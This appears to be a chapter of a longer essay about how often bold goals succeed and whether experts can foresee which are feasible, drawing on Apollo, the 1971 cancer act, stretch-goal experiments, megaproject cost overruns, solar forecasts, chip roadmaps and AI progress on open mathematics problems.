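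## Ambitious goals and what became of them

An author who prints a 5 percent estimate beside the title of the car-free story is telling residents that they will probably fail. Famous successes such as the Moon landing are weak evidence that people should try anyway, because people remember successes far better than failures. To judge whether bold goals are worth pursuing, we need to know how often they fail and whether anyone could have predicted which ones were feasible.

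### How Kennedy chose the Moon

On April 12, 1961, the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit, before any American had been to space. President Kennedy had shown little interest in going to the Moon. Three weeks earlier, according to Logsdon's *Project Apollo*, he had declined to restore the money for the Apollo spacecraft that his predecessor had cut. American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities* recounts that James Webb, the head of NASA, put the cost of a landing at more than $20 billion, and that Kennedy delayed his decision even after Gagarin's flight.

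In *Memorandum for Vice President*, dated April 20, Kennedy (1961) asked Lyndon Johnson which space program promised "dramatic results in which we could win". Johnson consulted Wernher von Braun, who had built the V-2 rocket for Nazi Germany and now ran NASA's rocket center. Von Braun's letter of April 29, *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States* (1961), listed each goal with its main obstacle, much as people do in mental contrasting.

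| Goal | Chance of beating the Soviets, in von Braun's view | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory in orbit with a crew | Not good, since the Soviets could launch one that year | The Soviets were first, in 1971 |
| A radio station landed softly on the Moon | "Sporting" | The Soviets were first, in 1966 |
| A crew sent around the Moon | "Sporting", in 1965 or 1966 | The Americans were first, in 1968 |
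| A crew landed on the Moon and brought home | "Excellent", in 1967 or 1968 | The Americans were first, in 1969 |

Of the United States' options in the space race, a Moon landing was the hardest and had the best odds of beating the Soviets. The Soviets already had a rocket that could do the easier things, but a landing needed one about ten times as powerful, which neither country had. Larger goals are usually less credible, but in a race a larger goal can be more feasible than a smaller one if it cancels the rival's head start.

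Kennedy announced the goal to Congress on May 25, 1961. Voros treats the landing as possible at that point but not yet plausible, because the knowledge didn't exist. But that February an internal NASA working group had reported that a landing needed no invention or breakthrough and could happen between 1968 and 1971. American Spacecraft's *A Meaning for Apollo* adds that Webb always thought the technology was largely within reach in 1961 and the management was harder. Before the speech, then, informed people already had a credible account of how to reach the moon, which makes the landing a weak example of a dream that became plausible because somebody wanted it.

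The story did not settle how to reach the Moon. NASA took more than a year to choose between flying straight there and joining spacecraft together in space. Von Braun had recommended developing a booster that would suit either method, so the engineers could still change the route after Kennedy had fixed the goal and the date.

The cost estimates varied far more than the dates. The working group estimated $7 billion for the landing program. In April, NASA estimated $33.7 billion for its whole ten-year plan if it tried for a landing in 1967, and Webb's deputy warned that catching up might cost $40 billion. The Planetary Society's *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* puts the cost of the lunar effort at $28 billion, or $338 billion in 2020 dollars. The working group's estimate was a quarter of that, but Kennedy had the higher estimates before he decided.

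Congress also gave him the money, raising NASA's budget by 89 percent over the previous year. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) estimates that the United States spent about $290 billion in 2025 dollars to reach its first moon landing, and will have spent about $105 billion on Artemis, its current lunar program, by the time Artemis lands anyone. A goal that was feasible for a government willing to pay the first sum might not have been feasible for one willing to pay only the second.

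### A cure for cancer by 1976

The success of Apollo made other goals seem more achievable. In December 1969, five months after the Moon landing, the campaigner Mary Lasker's committee paid for a newspaper advertisement headlined "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer" (KFF Health News, *The War on Cancer at 50*). In 1971 President Nixon called for the kind of effort that had split the atom and taken people to the Moon (National Cancer Institute, *President Richard Nixon*). He signed the National Cancer Act that December.

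The National Cancer Act of 1971 provided more than $1.6 billion, or about $10 billion in today's money, for research, training and a network of cancer centers. Its most optimistic supporters promised a cure by the country's bicentennial in 1976, according to The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective* (2021), but none had been found by then. The historian Robin Scheffler told Emanuel (2021), in *50 years ago this week President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act*, that by about 1978 people were calling the effort a "medical Vietnam".

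Some of the people behind the act could have predicted this. Benno Schmidt, who led the panel that drafted its framework, recalled in 1995 that nobody had known what cancer was, and that scientists needed to do basic research before they could hope to cure it. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible* contrasts his view with the public rhetoric. In *Moonshot Science*, Casadevall and Fang (2016) argue more generally that a moonshot can succeed when scientists understand the problem well enough that only engineering remains. Engineers in 1961 knew how a rocket worked and needed to build a much bigger one, whereas doctors in 1971 didn't know why cells become cancerous.

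A writer can apply this rule in advance by asking specialists whether any step needs a discovery that nobody has made. In both cases the specialists had the right answer before the politician spoke. The rule is less useful for goals such as the car-free city, which needs no new discovery and depends on how people vote.

The war on cancer missed its 1976 target, but the money wasn't wasted. Arthur Upton, who directed the National Cancer Institute in the late 1970s and often had to explain why his program lagged behind Apollo, wrote for the Cancer History Project that the effort's most important result was the growth in knowledge. *What Are the Reasons for Continuing Failures in Cancer Therapy* notes that methods from cancer research later helped scientists treat COVID-19, but that cancer is still the second most common cause of death in the United States. A modest promise might not have raised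 the money. But by 1977 Schmidt was asking Congress for patience, and he would have had less need to if nobody had set a date.

### Goals that look impossible

Management researchers have studied bold goals inside companies, where there are more cases to compare. They use the term "stretch goal" for one that seems impossible with an organization's present practices, skills and knowledge. Sitkin's example, in the lecture slides *Stretch Goals*, is Toyota's demand for a car twice as fuel-efficient as its existing ones, which led to the Prius.

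Sitkin, See and colleagues (2011), in *The paradox of stretch goals*, argue that the effect of a stretch goal depends on an organization's recent performance and its slack, meaning spare money, people and time. A confident organization with slack can treat the goal as an opportunity and survive a failed experiment. A struggling one is more likely to panic, change everything at once and lose the routines that still worked.

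| Recent performance | Slack | Expected effect of a stretch goal | How likely the organization is to adopt one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Plenty | Most helpful | Least likely |
| Good | Little | Neutral to harmful | Unlikely |
| Poor | Plenty | Neutral to helpful | Likely |
| Poor | Little | Most harmful | Most likely |

The organizations most tempted by stretch goals are the least able to bear the risk. A company in trouble hopes such a goal will rescue it, while a comfortable one sees no need to take the risk. The table presents a theory that was built from earlier research and not tested directly. *Stretch goals have enduring appeal, but are the right organisations using them?* (See, Miller and Sitkin, 2023) reports a later national survey in which about half the respondents said their employer had used a stretch goal in the past year. That shows the practice is common, but not whether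 the wrong organizations are using it.

*Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance* (Gary, Yang and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments with a computer simulation of an airline. Players ran the airline for ten simulated years, three times, making quarterly decisions about planes, hiring, fares, marketing and service. In the first experiment, the players were 39 teams of managers from an executive MBA program. Some teams had a goal of $60 million in total profit, which half the players in earlier trials had reached. The others had a goal of $315 million, which only the best tenth had reached.

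For teams with the moderate goal, average and median earnings were both between $112 million and $120 million. Teams with the stretch goal earned $144 million on average, but their median was only $6 million, because a few teams did extremely well and half ended with almost nothing or worse. In the second experiment, 59 students played alone, with moderate and stretch goals set the same way. Median earnings were $185 million with the stretch goal and $138 million with the moderate one, and the averages were $362 million and $149 million.

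Neither experiment showed a statistically significant gain in average or median profits, though results in the second favored stretch goals and a larger sample might have confirmed a gain. Profits clearly varied more with a stretch goal, about twice as much among the managers and more than four times as much among the students.

Only 19 percent of the teams and 13 percent of the students with a stretch goal reached it or came close. About 10 percent of people in the earlier trials had reached that level without being told to, so setting the goal seems to have raised the chance only a little. The students with stretch goals also became less committed to them after each round, and many quietly adopted easier ones.

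Gary and colleagues point out that books recommending stretch goals choose their examples after seeing which companies succeeded. Doing the same with their experiment would mean reporting only the top fifth of players.

A wider spread of outcomes is sometimes worth having. An investor who owns shares in fifty young companies can lose money on most of them and still profit from one Amazon, but a family with all its savings in one shop has nothing to offset a loss. Societies are like the investor when they can copy one another's successes. Suppose an experiment with car-free streets leaves a city 10 points worse off but has a one in ten chance of producing a design worth 40 to any city that uses it. The city's own expected gain is 4, which doesn't justify the experiment. If twenty cities would use the design, their combined expected gain is 80. Other cities therefore have a reason to help pay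 for the experiment, and writers have a reason to tell them about the failures as well as the successes.

### The hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman was more hopeful about people who misjudge how hard a project will be. In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), a study of eleven projects, mostly in poor countries, he argued that planners underestimate both the difficulties and their own ability to solve them. He called this the "hiding hand". Because planners don't see the difficulties, they start projects they would otherwise have refused, and when trouble comes they are already committed and find a way through.

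His best-known case was a paper mill in what was then East Pakistan. The mill depended on bamboo, which flowered and died over a wide area soon after production began. Its managers found bamboo elsewhere and began testing other plant species. Hirschman thought the planners might never have built the mill if they had known about the flowering.

If he was right, writers who make a goal look easier than it is help their readers. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015) tested his idea on 2,062 large projects in 104 countries. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher on large projects, and the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared each project's cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build. For benefits, they compared actual with expected use, normally in the first year.

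If a project is used less and costs more than forecast, it needs a high promised return to break even. The last column below is a rough calculation from their averages, assuming that benefits rise and fall with use.

| Type of project | Actual cost compared with the estimate | Actual use compared with the estimate | Promised benefit per dollar needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 196% | 89% | $2.20 |
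| Rail | 140% | 66% | $2.12 |
| Tunnels | 136% | 81% | $1.68 |
| Roads | 124% | 96% | $1.29 |

They had figures on both cost and use for 327 projects. In 22 percent of these, use exceeded its estimate by more than cost did, as Hirschman's theory requires. One was Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45 percent more than planned and carried 90 percent more traffic. In the other 78 percent, the hiding hand did harm. Planners didn't learn much from experience, since cost overruns were no smaller in later projects and shortfalls in use grew slightly.

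Flyvbjerg and Sunstein think some planners also deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits, because projects compete for money and the one that looks best gets it. Writers competing for readers with their visions of the future face a similar temptation.

Hirschman's defenders replied that such figures miss wider benefits. Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, answers with a review of transport projects in which wider benefits, where they existed, typically added 10 to 20 percent. Adding 20 percent to the rail figure raises use to 79 percent of the estimate, still far below the 140 percent for cost. One critic, Lavagnon Ika, asked World Bank supervisors to rate 161 past projects and found that the helpful hiding hand was four times as common as the harmful one. Flyvbjerg objects that supervisors remember their own projects favorably, and that Ika counted four of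 the seven points on the scale as success, so even random answers would have made most projects look successful. He also notes that the paper mill later failed.

Hirschman still has a point about some projects. The Sydney Opera House cost about fifteen times its first estimate, and its visitor numbers in 1973 would be a poor measure of its worth to the city. The test also covers only completed projects, so it misses any good ones that honest estimates may have stopped. But if planners underestimate both the difficulties and their own ingenuity, the remedy would be to estimate both better. The Great Belt bridge would have looked like a good investment to anyone who had foreseen its true cost and traffic.

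### Forecasting from similar projects

*How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, reports on a larger collection of more than 16,000 projects. About 48 percent met their budget, 8.5 percent met both budget and schedule, and 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits. These standards are strict, since a project that opens a month late counts as a miss, but someone who promises all three is still almost certainly wrong about at least one.

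Flyvbjerg's solution is a method called reference class forecasting. A planner finds a group of similar past projects, works out how far their results differed from their estimates, and adjusts the new estimate by the same amount. The planner deliberately ignores any reasons for thinking the new project is special, because the earlier planners had such reasons too.

In 2004, reviewers used past rail projects to check the budget for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its planners had estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added an allowance that brought the total to £320 million. The reviewers estimated that the city should budget £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget, and £400 million for a four in five chance. Most of the route, from the city center to the airport, opened in 2014 as part of a later scheme, which was about three years late and cost £776 million against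 a budget of £545 million.

If the car-free city's railway performs as past ones have, about a third of the expected passengers won't turn up. But most of those railways competed with cars, and people in the car-free city would have nothing else to take. The planner can look instead at places that restricted driving, but there are fewer of them and none went as far. The choice of comparison matters most for the boldest goals, which, like a Moon landing in 1961, have no precedent.

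### Solar power and forecasts that were too low

Official forecasters have also been far too cautious about some goals. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar power, and the International Energy Agency, which advises rich countries on energy, expected 244 by 2030. The Economist reported in 2024 that the world reached that level in 2016. The forecast implied growth of 12 percent a year, but actual growth averaged 40 percent. The agency raised its forecasts in later reports, but for most of the following decade the world still installed far more than the agency expected.

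The agency describes these figures as scenarios of what follows from governments' policies, not as forecasts. That is a fair distinction, but policy was part of what the figures got wrong. In 2000 Germany guaranteed high prices for twenty years to anyone who sold solar power to the grid. This created demand for panels, which gave manufacturers, later mostly in China, a reason to build large factories. Each doubling of total production cut the price of panels by around 20 percent, so more countries could afford to support them. A scenario that assumes fixed policies leaves out the people working to change them, just as an estimate of the car-free city's chances can leave out its voters.

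Overly optimistic forecasts are just as easy to find. In the early 1970s American officials expected the country to have about 1,000 nuclear reactors by 2000, but it had 104. So the record doesn't support a general rule that informed people are too timid. Flyvbjerg and Gardner suggest why solar and nuclear power turned out differently. Solar projects ran about 1 percent over budget on average, compared with 120 percent for nuclear ones. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical factory-made panels, and manufacturers can learn from the panels they have already made. A reactor is one enormous object that engineers build slowly and often redesign. Someone judging a bold goal can therefore ask whether people could reach it by repeating something small.

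### A target the whole industry shared

Some forecasts come true partly because people believe them. In 1965 the American engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip had been doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for another ten years. In 1975 he revised his prediction to a doubling every two years. The prediction, known as Moore's law, held for decades.

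Making a better chip takes new optical machines, chemicals and design software, which different companies spend years developing. A supplier has no customers if it finishes too early and loses them to a rival if it finishes too late. From the early 1990s American chipmakers published a joint roadmap giving the date by which each part of the process had to be ready, so each company could invest on the assumption that the others would be on time. The roadmap became international later that decade. Gordon Moore called Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy.

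The roadmap's goals were ambitious, and its tables marked in red any requirement that nobody yet knew how to meet in a factory, so researchers could see where they were needed. Writers of long-range visions could easily do the same, but few do.

A shared target worked in chipmaking because it continued an existing trend, came due every two or three years, and hurt any company that missed it. The 1.5°C climate limit had none of these advantages. Even in computing, believing in a target was not always enough. The roadmaps also projected that chips would keep running at ever higher speeds, but in the mid-2000s the heat became too great and speeds levelled off. In 1982 Japan's government and computer companies agreed on a ten-year program to build machines that could reason and converse, but it ended in 1992 without producing them.

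### Open problems in mathematics

Informed people recently judged a goal in mathematics implausible and were wrong. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and forecasters with excellent records when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The forecasters gave it a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025.

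Soon afterwards, AI was solving open problems in research mathematics. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows AI closely, notes that each solution cost less than $2,000 to find. In "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

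Past experience gave no reason to expect this. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimated, from a list of well-known conjectures, that half remain open after about 100 years. At that rate, mathematicians would need some 56 years to settle 32 problems out of 100. The two lists differ, but that can't explain such a large gap. A reference class forecast would have been badly wrong, because every project in the class had depended on human mathematicians.

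In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz recalls that people used to gloat about how bad language models were at mathematics. If a novelist in 2023 had written about a wave of AI proofs in 2026, mathematicians would probably have called it implausible, and following their advice would have made the novel less accurate.

Even here, looking only at the successes can mislead. Willison points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. The count of 32 doesn't have this weakness, because djbinder ranked the problems by their place in the literature and, unlike most people who record bold goals, counted the unsolved ones too.

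These problems are also exceptions to the rule that explained the war on cancer, since each needed an idea that nobody had yet had. The difference may be that failed attempts take less time and do less harm. An AI can try a proof thousands of times, and a computer can check each attempt immediately, while a cancer drug needs years of trials and puts patients at risk. The car-free city is somewhere in between. A council can close a street for one summer and reopen it in the fall if residents hate it, but that won't show whether 300,000 people would take the tram.
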